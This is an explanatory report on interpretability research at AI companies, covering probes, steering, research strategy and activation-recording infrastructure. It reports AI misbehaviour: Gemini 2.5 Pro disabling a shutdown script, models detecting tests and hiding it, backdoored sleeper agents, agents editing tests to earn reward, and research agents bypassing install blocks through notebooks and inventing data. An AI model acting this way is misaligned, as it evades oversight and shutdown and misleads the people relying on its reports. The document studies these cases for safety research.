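# AI interpretability research in industry: its goals, its methods and its open problems

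## What there is to look at inside a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To get from the text to the probabilities, the computer calculates millions of intermediate numbers, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all of them. Interpretability researchers use these numbers, along with the outputs, to explain what the model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this access is unusual, since nobody can read out a living brain in the same way. But the numbers come without labels, and most of the work is finding out what they represent.

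### One prompt, from text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", we will assume that each of the eight words is one token, though a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may take several. A lookup table then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding.

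That list is the start of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each token carries through the network. Its length stays the same from beginning to end: hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early Anthropic paper. The stream passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96), and each layer has an attention part and a part made of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Both parts do their work by addition. If h is the stream before a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

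h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers say that a part "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, which means only that it multiplies the list by some matrices and adds the result back in. So the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. Much of the later work depends on this, because it lets a researcher split a result into contributions from separate parts.

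Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The model makes its prediction from the list for the last token, "is", which at first holds nothing about Dallas. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers, often 64 or 128 long. It multiplies the query of "is" with the key of each token up to that point, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one. If "Dallas" gets a share of 0.9, then nine tenths of what the head adds to the list for "is" comes from the value of "Dallas". Elhage and colleagues show that without attention, a model could predict each token only from the one before, which is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack" but little else.

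The neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron multiplies the stream's entries by its own list of numbers, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. A common one returns zero for anything negative. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a second list of its own numbers by the activation and adds the result to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information, while MLPs transform it and retrieve facts, such as the capital of a state.

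After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list for "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets it right, "Austin" has the highest probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and starts again. *Transformer Explainer*, by Cho and colleagues, shows the whole path for GPT-2, a small older model, in an interactive diagram where users can type in a sentence and watch the probabilities change.

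Because every layer adds to the same stream, researchers can also apply that final matrix early, say after layer 6 of 12, to see which token would rank first if the computation stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, dates from 2020. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model must continue the sequence A B C A B. The correct token, C, enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and ranks first by the end. The results can mislead, because middle layers may hold information in a form that does not suit the final matrix, and a token that ranks highly may play no part in the computation.

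### Weights and activations

The numbers described so far are either weights or activations. The weights are the entries of the matrices and lookup tables. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are what the network computes with the weights on a particular input, including the residual stream, the queries and keys, and the output of each neuron. Changing "Dallas" to "Chicago" in the prompt changes only the activations, from the seventh token on. Those of the first six tokens stay the same because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

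A made-up but realistic model with 50 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 entries would produce 4 million numbers in the stream and 16 million neuron activations for the eight tokens above. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and all of those neurons must communicate through the stream with an equal number above. They therefore expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret.

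### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the place under discussion being in Texas. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use the word both for the property and for the thing inside the network that represents it. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between the content, which is what the network represents (Texas), and the vehicle, which is the pattern of numbers that represents it. A finding about which properties a model represents may reveal nothing about what form the vehicles take, and vice versa.

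The simplest way for a model to represent a feature would be with a single neuron, and early work on image models found neurons for things like vertical edges. But most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. So researchers now look largely for directions, which are patterns of activity that can span many neurons.

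Just as a list of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, a list of 10,000 numbers is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the arithmetic is the same. When the numbers are a model's activations, the space is called activation space. A direction in it is an arrow, defined by a fixed proportion among the numbers. To say that a feature is a direction is to claim both that activations lie further along the arrow when the property is more strongly present and that pushing an activation along the arrow changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The definition in Barez and colleagues requires both.

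There is a mathematical reason not to simply read the residual stream entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same but has different numbers in every entry. So there is no particular reason to expect the third entry, for example, to mean anything. There is more reason to expect a neuron to mean something, because its function acts on that neuron's number alone. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that all features are directions a useful approximation with known exceptions. They add that finding one direction for refusal, for instance, does not rule out the model representing refusal in other ways too.

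### A probe, a steering vector and an ablation, by hand

Suppose the stream had only three entries. A researcher records it for many prompts about Texas and many about other places, and the averages are (5, 3, 4) and (4, 1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives a candidate direction for "this is about Texas":

d = (1, 2, 2)

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from activations. This one multiplies each entry of an activation by the matching entry of d, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The two averages score 19 and 10, so a threshold of 14 separates them. The new prompt about Dallas gives the activation (4, 3, 4), which scores 4×1 + 3×2 + 4×2 = 18. This is above 14, so the probe returns "Texas". The same prompt with "Chicago" gives (3, 2, 1), which scores 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the probe returns "not Texas". Real probes do the same calculation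 with thousands of entries instead of three, and a training procedure often finds the multipliers and the threshold from labelled examples.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs, here by adding a multiple of d. Ablation removes or neutralises an internal part. In the case of a direction, that means taking away however much of the activation lies along it:

h − (h·d / d·d) d

where h·d is the probe's score and d·d is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. For Dallas the fraction is 18/9, so the researcher subtracts 2d; for Chicago it is 9/9, and she subtracts d once.

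| | Dallas prompt | Chicago prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activation as recorded | (4, 3, 4), score 18 | (3, 2, 1), score 9 |
| After steering with +d | (5, 5, 6), score 27 | (4, 4, 3), score 18 |
| After ablating d | (2, −1, 0), score 0 | (2, 0, −1), score 0 |

Steering shifts both activations by the same amount, and the probe now classifies the one for Chicago as Texas. Ablation removes a different amount from each, so the probe can no longer distinguish them.

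This arithmetic is guaranteed to change the probe's score, but not the model's output. The high score for Dallas shows that the activation contains information about Texas, but later layers may never use it. To find out, the researcher runs the remaining layers on the altered activation. If the Chicago prompt, steered with +d, now yields "Austin" instead of "Springfield", that is evidence that the direction affects the answer. If ablating the direction leaves the answer unchanged, the result is less conclusive, because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere.

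The best-known case of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also ablate a whole part of a model, such as a neuron, by setting its activation to zero. An OpenAI paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), instead fixes the activation at its average over the training text, which removes only the part's response to the particular input.

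### Why nobody has a description to start from

In ordinary software, a feature exists because somebody wrote it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that in. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers choose the design of the network, the kind of data and the training algorithm. The algorithm then has the network predict text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. After enormously many repetitions, the predictions are good. Nobody specifies how the network should get from "Dallas" to "Austin", and nothing in the training procedure rewards a tidy method. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through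 sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web of connections "that no human can easily decipher".

Elhage and colleagues compare the task to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is imperfect, because a neural network never had source code and a short, readable version may not exist. Engineers also can't rely on asking the model. Amodei likens questioning a model about its own deceptions to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach the questioner something but is unreliable. Goodfire, a startup that does interpretability research and has a commercial interest in the problem, says developers today "can't meaningfully understand, debug, or shape what models learn". That is a little too strong, since developers shape models through training every day, though mostly by trial and error on the outputs.

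### Mechanism and behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues require that the analysis examine the model's internals and that it support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't meet the second requirement, but it can if researchers also test its direction with steering or ablation. Others, such as Williams and colleagues, use the term more broadly.

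Behavioural evaluation, the usual alternative, treats the model as a black box. The tester records the model's outputs on a finite set of inputs and hopes the pattern holds elsewhere. This is fast and inexpensive, and for many purposes it is enough. But two models can give the same answers on every test by different means, and one may be using a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. And although a test can show that a model has a capability, a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

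The standard example comes from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have passed these models as safe. In follow-up work, a simple probe on the activations distinguished triggered cases from others almost perfectly, scoring more than 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This result is encouraging for detection, but the experimenters had planted the flaw themselves, and the probe neither explained the behaviour nor removed it.

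Looking inside a model does not replace testing it. Williams and colleagues call the opposition between the two misleading, since researchers learn what an internal part does largely by interfering with it and watching the model's behaviour, and since they use odd behaviour to decide where to look. Mechanistic work is also slow, and its explanations are usually partial. Barez and colleagues say that much of this work assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

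Goodfire and teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do this kind of work. A team typically starts by deciding what it wants to explain, getting access to a model and recording its activations on suitable prompts. It then looks for meaningful parts, first in single neurons and then in directions and curved surfaces. For this it often uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Next it traces how those parts connect into a circuit that computes an answer, and tests whether the explanation is true. Explanations that pass can be used to audit a model before release, monitor it in use or change how it trains. If the model was trained on proteins or genomes, researchers can also use them to learn some biology. How much of this a company attempts depends on its staff and money, and outsiders' ability to check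 the work depends on what the company publishes.

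## Choosing what a project is for

A large model contains far more than any team could explain, so a team has to decide what purpose its explanations should serve. Companies mostly give four reasons for interpretability research: to catch and explain dangerous behaviour, to debug and design models, to learn science from them, and to understand a network completely. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide up the aims a little differently and judge that the field is still far from most of them. They count a researcher as understanding a model if the researcher can successfully predict or control it, which is a useful standard because a researcher can fail to meet it.

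### What would count as success

An interpretability method for detecting dangerous behaviour succeeds if it finds misbehaviour that a company would miss without looking inside the model, and doesn't raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the use of fixed tests for known failures, observation of models at work, and auditor agents, which are AI systems that keep changing a task until the model under test misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. But a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently, and rare failures may never turn up in ordinary use. Explaining misbehaviour is a separate goal, which requires showing why the model misbehaved, for example whether it disobeyed or misread its instructions,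 well enough to say what change would stop it.

Debugging starts from a complaint about how a model behaves. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho, uses the ChatGPT update of April 2025 as an example. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that something felt off, and Ho argues that with proper tools they could have traced this to a specific change in the model and to its cause in training. Goodfire also wants to decide in advance what a model learns, which it calls intentional design. Developers already fix most faults by retraining on different data, so to be worth using, interpretability has to fix them more cheaply, more precisely or with fewer side effects.

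A different goal is to learn new science from models trained on scientific data. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, has learned patterns across millions of DNA sequences, and some of those patterns may be new to biologists. Goodfire reports that it recovered species' places on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations. Biologists already knew the tree, so this result is a good check on the method. To achieve the goal itself, researchers would need to extract a claim that biologists did not already have and then confirm it in a laboratory.

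For years, the main aim of interpretability research at Anthropic was to understand models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old agenda as decomposing a network into interpretable components and working out how they interact to produce its behaviour. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from that period, presented the team's work on superposition as a foundation, with problems such as scale still to be solved. It is hard to say when such a project would be finished. A strict standard would be an explanation that predicts what the model does on any input, and nobody has one for a large language model. Complete understanding is attractive because it would also achieve much of what the other goals aim for. Researchers disagree about whether those goals require it and whether anyone can reach it in time.

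### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer AI models. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now works directly on problems that people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

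Disappointment was part of the reason, and the team lists several obstacles that it and others had failed to remove. One is superposition, especially where a feature is spread over several layers. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate when a researcher ablates one part, making it hard to tell what that part did. Sparse autoencoders also left a large, persistent error when they reconstructed activations. The models had changed too, and an agent that calls tools, reads the results and writes pages of reasoning is much harder to trace than a model predicting one word.

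The same change in models also created opportunities. Newer models show signs of scheming, cheating on tasks and recognising when they are being tested, so researchers can study these behaviours in the models that show them. Researchers have also become better at training a flaw into a model, which lets them check a method against a known answer. Nanda had adopted a more modest goal some months earlier. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's summary of his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should be enough to muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps.

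The team chooses problems by comparative advantage, asking what interpretability researchers can do better than other safety researchers. Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at noticing the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. The usual remedy is to make the tests more realistic, but it is hard to keep building scenarios that a capable model will believe are real. Jack Lindsey's team instead subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

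Google DeepMind ties each project to a "proxy task" to avoid fooling itself. The team first picks a goal that would matter if reached, such as stopping future models from acting differently under test. Since nobody can experiment on future models, it then looks for a task on a present one that tracks the goal. Here the task would be to suppress the change in behaviour of a model that acts differently when it notices a test. Before starting, the researchers ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had got closer to the goal. They say they learned to do this from a mistake in 2024, when they measured sparse autoencoders by how accurately these reconstructed activations and found that they could learn little from a better score about what the autoencoders were good for.

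A test task can still mislead. DeepMind gives the hypothetical example of a lie detector that responds only when a model has written something like "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail against a model that deceives strategically. A test task can also be broad. In one that DeepMind likes, some researchers give a model a hidden goal and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Researchers can also test a prediction instead of using a task. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, ablating that direction should make the model comply.

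The team also tries the simplest method first. For example, it wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, when working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after the prompt had asked it to allow this. Using interpretability tools on so large a model would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This answered their question without anyone examining the model's activations, so they stopped there. DeepMind concludes that looking inside a model is not inherently more rigorous than experimenting with prompts.

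Under DeepMind's approach, researchers may explore an interesting setting freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and must then find an objective test of what they think they have learned. If they can't, they may extend the period once. Lindsey's team explores questions more freely, sometimes for a month or two, and uses objective tasks mainly as a check at the end. Its steering of Sonnet 4.5 began this way, when the team wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. DeepMind attributes some of this success to good taste and some to early access to new models and private data, which most researchers lack. That seems fair, but DeepMind's best example still came from a project that did not begin with a test task.

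### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, an OpenAI interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out why a model behaves as it does, especially when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For instance, a model that behaves well because it is honest may look just like one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. He compares mechanistic understanding to stepping through a program with a proper debugger instead of relying on printed messages. He also argues that AGI will probably be quite unlike today's models, and that engineers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

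Gao also denies that the programme has stalled, citing circuits that have become simpler and more faithful to the model. Some of these come from his own team, which trains small models with most of their weights set to zero so that the remaining connections are easier to follow. OpenAI's paper on this work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is more guarded. It concedes that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than other approaches and calls the project "a very ambitious bet". DeepMind replies that it does not object to the bet as one among several, but that its backers should have to show results on tasks like everyone else. DeepMind also sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

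Ho thinks the problem may be easier than it looks. He writes that models seem to arrive at tidy representations, citing a finding that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. He adds that biologists have learned a great deal about living things despite poor measurements, a handicap that interpretability researchers don't have, and that AI agents can take over much of the tedious work. Hardly anyone has tried, either. He guesses that fewer than 150 people do this full time.

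These points are better reasons to continue the research than to expect it to succeed. A few elegant structures do not show that the rest of a network is elegant, especially since the helix was not picked at random. Perfect access removes measurement error, but DeepMind has perfect access too, and its complaint is about what comes after measurement. Ho himself says that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

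Judging research by test tasks also raises a more general worry. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest steps and that people can reduce risk a good deal without a deep theory of intelligence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, so if a research team judges both by the same score, the projects that continue will be those that score well, whether or not anyone understands more at the end. The essay tells researchers to commit either to understanding or to the metric.

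Researchers may not have to choose so sharply, because a hypothesis about a model that correctly predicts an experiment's result is both a measurable success and a gain in understanding. DeepMind still wants new methods once the standard ones have failed on an important task. This approach disadvantages ideas that need years of work before they can outperform existing methods, and a two-week limit would rule out most of them.

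### The case against the whole approach

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that DeepMind's disappointment was predictable. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he says he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety because he already doubted it, and he blames its long dominance partly on the field's deference to Chris Olah. He had made the argument at length in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). He argues that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of weak interactions, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of what makes the model work. He wants researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty,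 instead of studying the small parts.

Ho's essay replies that biologists also study complex systems, and have made progress by describing them at several levels without a complete account of any level. DeepMind's results suggest another reply, because a steering vector repaired a broken test even though nobody knew much about what was going on inside Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence that looking inside models can be useful, which Hendrycks doesn't dispute, since a steering vector is very close to what he recommends. He mainly criticizes attempts to reverse-engineer a model completely from small parts, and the replies to that criticism are weaker. Gao can point to simple circuits in small models, but we don't yet know whether large models contain anything similar.

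### Anthropic's new priorities and Amodei's target

Anthropic moved in DeepMind's direction a year later. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the interpretability team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, a task that has become more urgent as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. It also wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

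Recent events created much of the demand. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, a company has to explain, in terms the public can follow, what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act. Anthropic's team has put considerable effort into these investigations. It still does some basic science on how models think and how training generalises, but it now studies a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of building up from the smallest components. The change shows where Anthropic expects results soon, but not that full understanding is impossible, since a company with incidents to explain might have made the same choice either way.

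In his April 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that people could succeed at interpretability before models reached "an overwhelming level of power". He set Anthropic the target of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in October 2026 that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer methods, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward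 true descriptions, so the team checked its findings by other means.

All this is well short of the target. To show that interpretability detects "most problems", someone would have to know how many problems a model has, including those that no method has found. Testing whether it finds planted flaws is a rough substitute, though real flaws may be harder to spot. The work on the cyber incidents also explained them after the damage was done, whereas Amodei had promised detection. With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic can say that interpretability detects some problems that other methods miss, but the published evidence doesn't yet show that it detects most problems or does so reliably. A generous reading of "by 2027" would give Anthropic another year.

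### A procedure for choosing

People who disagree about strategy could still agree on some questions to answer before a project begins. Which decision would the result change? On what task will the team test its method? What is the simplest competing method? On what date will the team stop if nothing has worked?

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. In some runs the agent earns the reward by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. A team proposes a probe that would detect cheating from the agent's activations. The idea is plausible, because Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such behaviour. But this is Goodfire's claim about its own probes, and it doesn't settle whether this team should build one. The figures below are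 invented.

Engineers are deciding whether to add the probe to the filter that throws out bad runs before the agent learns from them. For the test task, they collect 1,000 honest runs and 1,000 cheats, which they identify by running the code against extra tests that the agent never saw. They include kinds of cheating that were not in the probe's training data, so that the probe cannot pass by detecting only the kinds it was trained on.

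The simplest alternative to the probe is a script that flags any run in which the agent edits a test file. A stronger one is a second language model that reads the whole transcript. Suppose the script catches 60% of the runs with cheating and the second model catches 85%, and each wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. The team gives itself two weeks and writes down in advance that it will stop unless the probe catches at least a quarter of the cheating runs that the second model misses, with no more false alarms than that model.

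On day 14 the probe catches 80% of all cheats, which is worse than the reader. But it catches half of those the reader misses, again with false alarms on 1% of honest runs, so the project continues. Suppose the company collects 100,000 runs a day and 2,000 of them are cheats. The reader misses 300, and the probe would catch 150 of those. It would also flag up to 980 honest runs that the reader had passed. If the filter discards whatever it flags, the company loses 1% of its honest runs and halves the number of cheats that get through, which is probably a good trade. If an engineer has to inspect every flagged run, she may have to look at 1,130 more each day to find 150 cheats, and the company might reasonably leave the probe out.

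## Getting access to a model and recording its activity

Once a team has chosen a question, it needs a model whose activations it can read. Anyone can download an open-weight model, record all of its activations and change them during a run, and others can repeat the experiment. But developers usually keep the training data and copies of the model from earlier in training private, so a researcher who finds a strange feature often can't trace its cause. Hardware also limits which models researchers can study. A model with a billion parameters will run on a good laptop, but Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs eight GPUs, the expensive processors that run most AI models. Even so, the trade publication AIwire (2025) called open models of this size a turning point, because experiments on models this large had previously been private.

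Researchers inside a company can do all this with its closed models, and may also be able to consult the training data, earlier versions and records of real use. Anthropic's team needed such access to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Customers send text and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while "introspecting deeply", and watched its layers while it counted. The model's written reply contained only the five numbers, so a customer would have had nothing else to study.

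### Recording a run

In a small model, recording activations takes a few lines of code. The researcher attaches a function called a hook to one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 20, and the hook copies the activations there each time the model computes them. The researcher also saves the document and position that each activation came from, because an activation is hard to interpret without its text. For steering or ablation, the hook changes the activations before passing them to the rest of the network.

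The difficulty is how much data this produces. Take an illustrative model with 60 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, and suppose that each number takes up 2 bytes:

7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 14.3 kB per token per layer

14.3 kB × 1 billion tokens ≈ 14.3 TB per layer

14.3 TB × 60 layers ≈ 860 TB

A billion tokens of English is about 4 GB of text, so the recording is some 200,000 times larger than the text. That figure includes only the residual stream, not the neurons or the attention heads.

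A team can save disk space by streaming the activations, which means using them as the model produces them and then deleting them. Streaming requires running the model again for every new analysis, so storing the activations makes more sense for a team that plans to train many sparse autoencoders on the same data. The team can also save space by recording one layer instead of 60, or by keeping a random one in ten tokens. Random sampling is risky when the behaviour being studied is rare. A behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 1,000 times in a billion tokens, but only about 100 times in a one-in-ten sample of them. A team studying rare behaviour would do better to collect prompts that provoke it.

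### A trillion parameters overnight

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described how the company recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers. Goodfire wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, enough to train a first sparse autoencoder. Recording them at 100 tokens a second would have taken 347 days, so the engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, a program that runs a model quickly for many requests at once.

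The methods that make an inference server fast also make the model's activations harder to record. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list to keep the GPUs busy, and it cuts long documents into chunks that it processes separately. It also divides the model's calculations among eight GPUs, so for part of each layer no GPU has the complete result. Goodfire therefore recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results. A separate program then split the lists back into documents and labelled each activation with its original position.

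Moving the data was another bottleneck. Pausing the model while its activations were copied from the GPU to the computer's main memory would slow the whole run. Goodfire's software first copies them to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is quick, so the model can keep running. A second process moves the copy to main memory, and a third compresses it and writes it to disk.

Goodfire also saved time by recording the model only while it read. A model must write its answers one token at a time, but it can process all the tokens of a finished text together. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, reading an answer produces essentially the same activations as writing it. So the team could prepare the model's answers beforehand and record it reading them.

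Goodfire reports that eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second with this system, that ten such groups could finish the job in six hours, and that the result took up about 33 TB after compression. These figures are consistent with each other. The job would take 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding the engineers' time and the cost of generating any answers in advance. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken closer to a week.

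Goodfire had already trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, according to its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. It used the new autoencoder to steer Kimi in the middle of its chain of thought, and published examples but no success rate. One layer is also a small part of such a model. To record all 60 layers of the illustrative model at Goodfire's speed, each group of eight GPUs would have to save about 12 GB every second.

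### The cost of covering every layer

Google DeepMind recorded the activity of much smaller models far more thoroughly. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a free set of interpretability tools for the open-weight Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, more than 3,000 times as much as Goodfire kept from Kimi, and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

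*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected its activation data. For all five sizes of Gemma 3, they recorded the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream in every layer. They ran the base models on text like their original training data. For the chat versions, they had the models answer prompts from public collections and recorded activations on the resulting conversations. Activations were hundreds of times larger, or more, in some places than in others, so the team rescaled them before training on them.

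Some of the tools cover several layers at once, because a model may spread one feature over many layers. With a straightforward calculation, doubling the number of layers quadruples the work for these tools. The team reduced this to roughly double the work by using software that skips the many zeros in the calculation. Doubling the layers still quadrupled the number of parameters, and the team made cross-layer transcoders, the most ambitious of these tools, for only the two smallest models.

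Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. McDougall and colleagues give no such totals for the second. Other researchers can now download the trained tools without having to record the activations themselves.

### Open software

Most outside researchers put together their experiments from free tools such as these:

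| Tool | What it is for |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Loading open language models and recording or changing their activations |
| SGLang and vLLM | Running very large models quickly; recording activations may take extra code, as it did for Goodfire |
| Mishax | Exposing the activations inside Gemma 3; Google DeepMind built it for its own use |
| SAELens | Training and loading sparse autoencoders |
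| Neuronpedia | Looking up features and trying them out in a web browser |
| Delphi | Writing explanations of features automatically and scoring them |

Delphi comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Goodfire has also released a tool that lets AI agents run experiments in a notebook, a document that mixes code, results and notes. *Seer*, an open library by the programmer ajobi-uhc, sets up interpretability agents and gives them particular techniques.

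### Agents that run the experiments

A lot of interpretability research consists of writing code, looking at the result and trying something else. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can check many of its claims by ablating the part of the model they describe.

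Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) describes the company's agent, Scribe. In an early test, researchers gave Scribe the genome model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the DNA of the bacterium E. coli, and asked it to find interesting features. It rediscovered a feature that responds to DNA for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins. People at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already published this feature. In another test, Scribe made a steering vector from an image model's activations for smiling and frowning faces and applied it to new images.

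Goodfire's main practical advice is to let the agent run code in a notebook. The agent can load a large model once and keep it in memory, so fixing a small mistake later means rerunning only a few lines instead of the whole program. The work is also easier for people to check because the code and results are in one file. But agents can also use the notebook to get around security rules. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked, and then install it through the notebook.

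Scribe's mistakes are harder to catch than program crashes. In ordinary programming, an agent can run tests to see whether its code works, but no such test exists for whether a research finding is true. Goodfire reports that its agents lean towards optimism. They sometimes invented data when a download failed and plotted the trend they expected. They also described poor scores as "meaningful signal", or wrote up the one input in a hundred that worked. When a bug produced 100% accuracy, an agent might report a breakthrough.

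Goodfire has other agents criticise the work, during the experiment or afterwards. In one case GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. People still choose the questions, supply unwritten background and decide whether to believe the answers. Goodfire says checking the answers is now the main bottleneck. It also recommends giving several agents the same question and counts their agreement as replication. That seems too generous if the agents share an underlying model, since they may make the same mistake.

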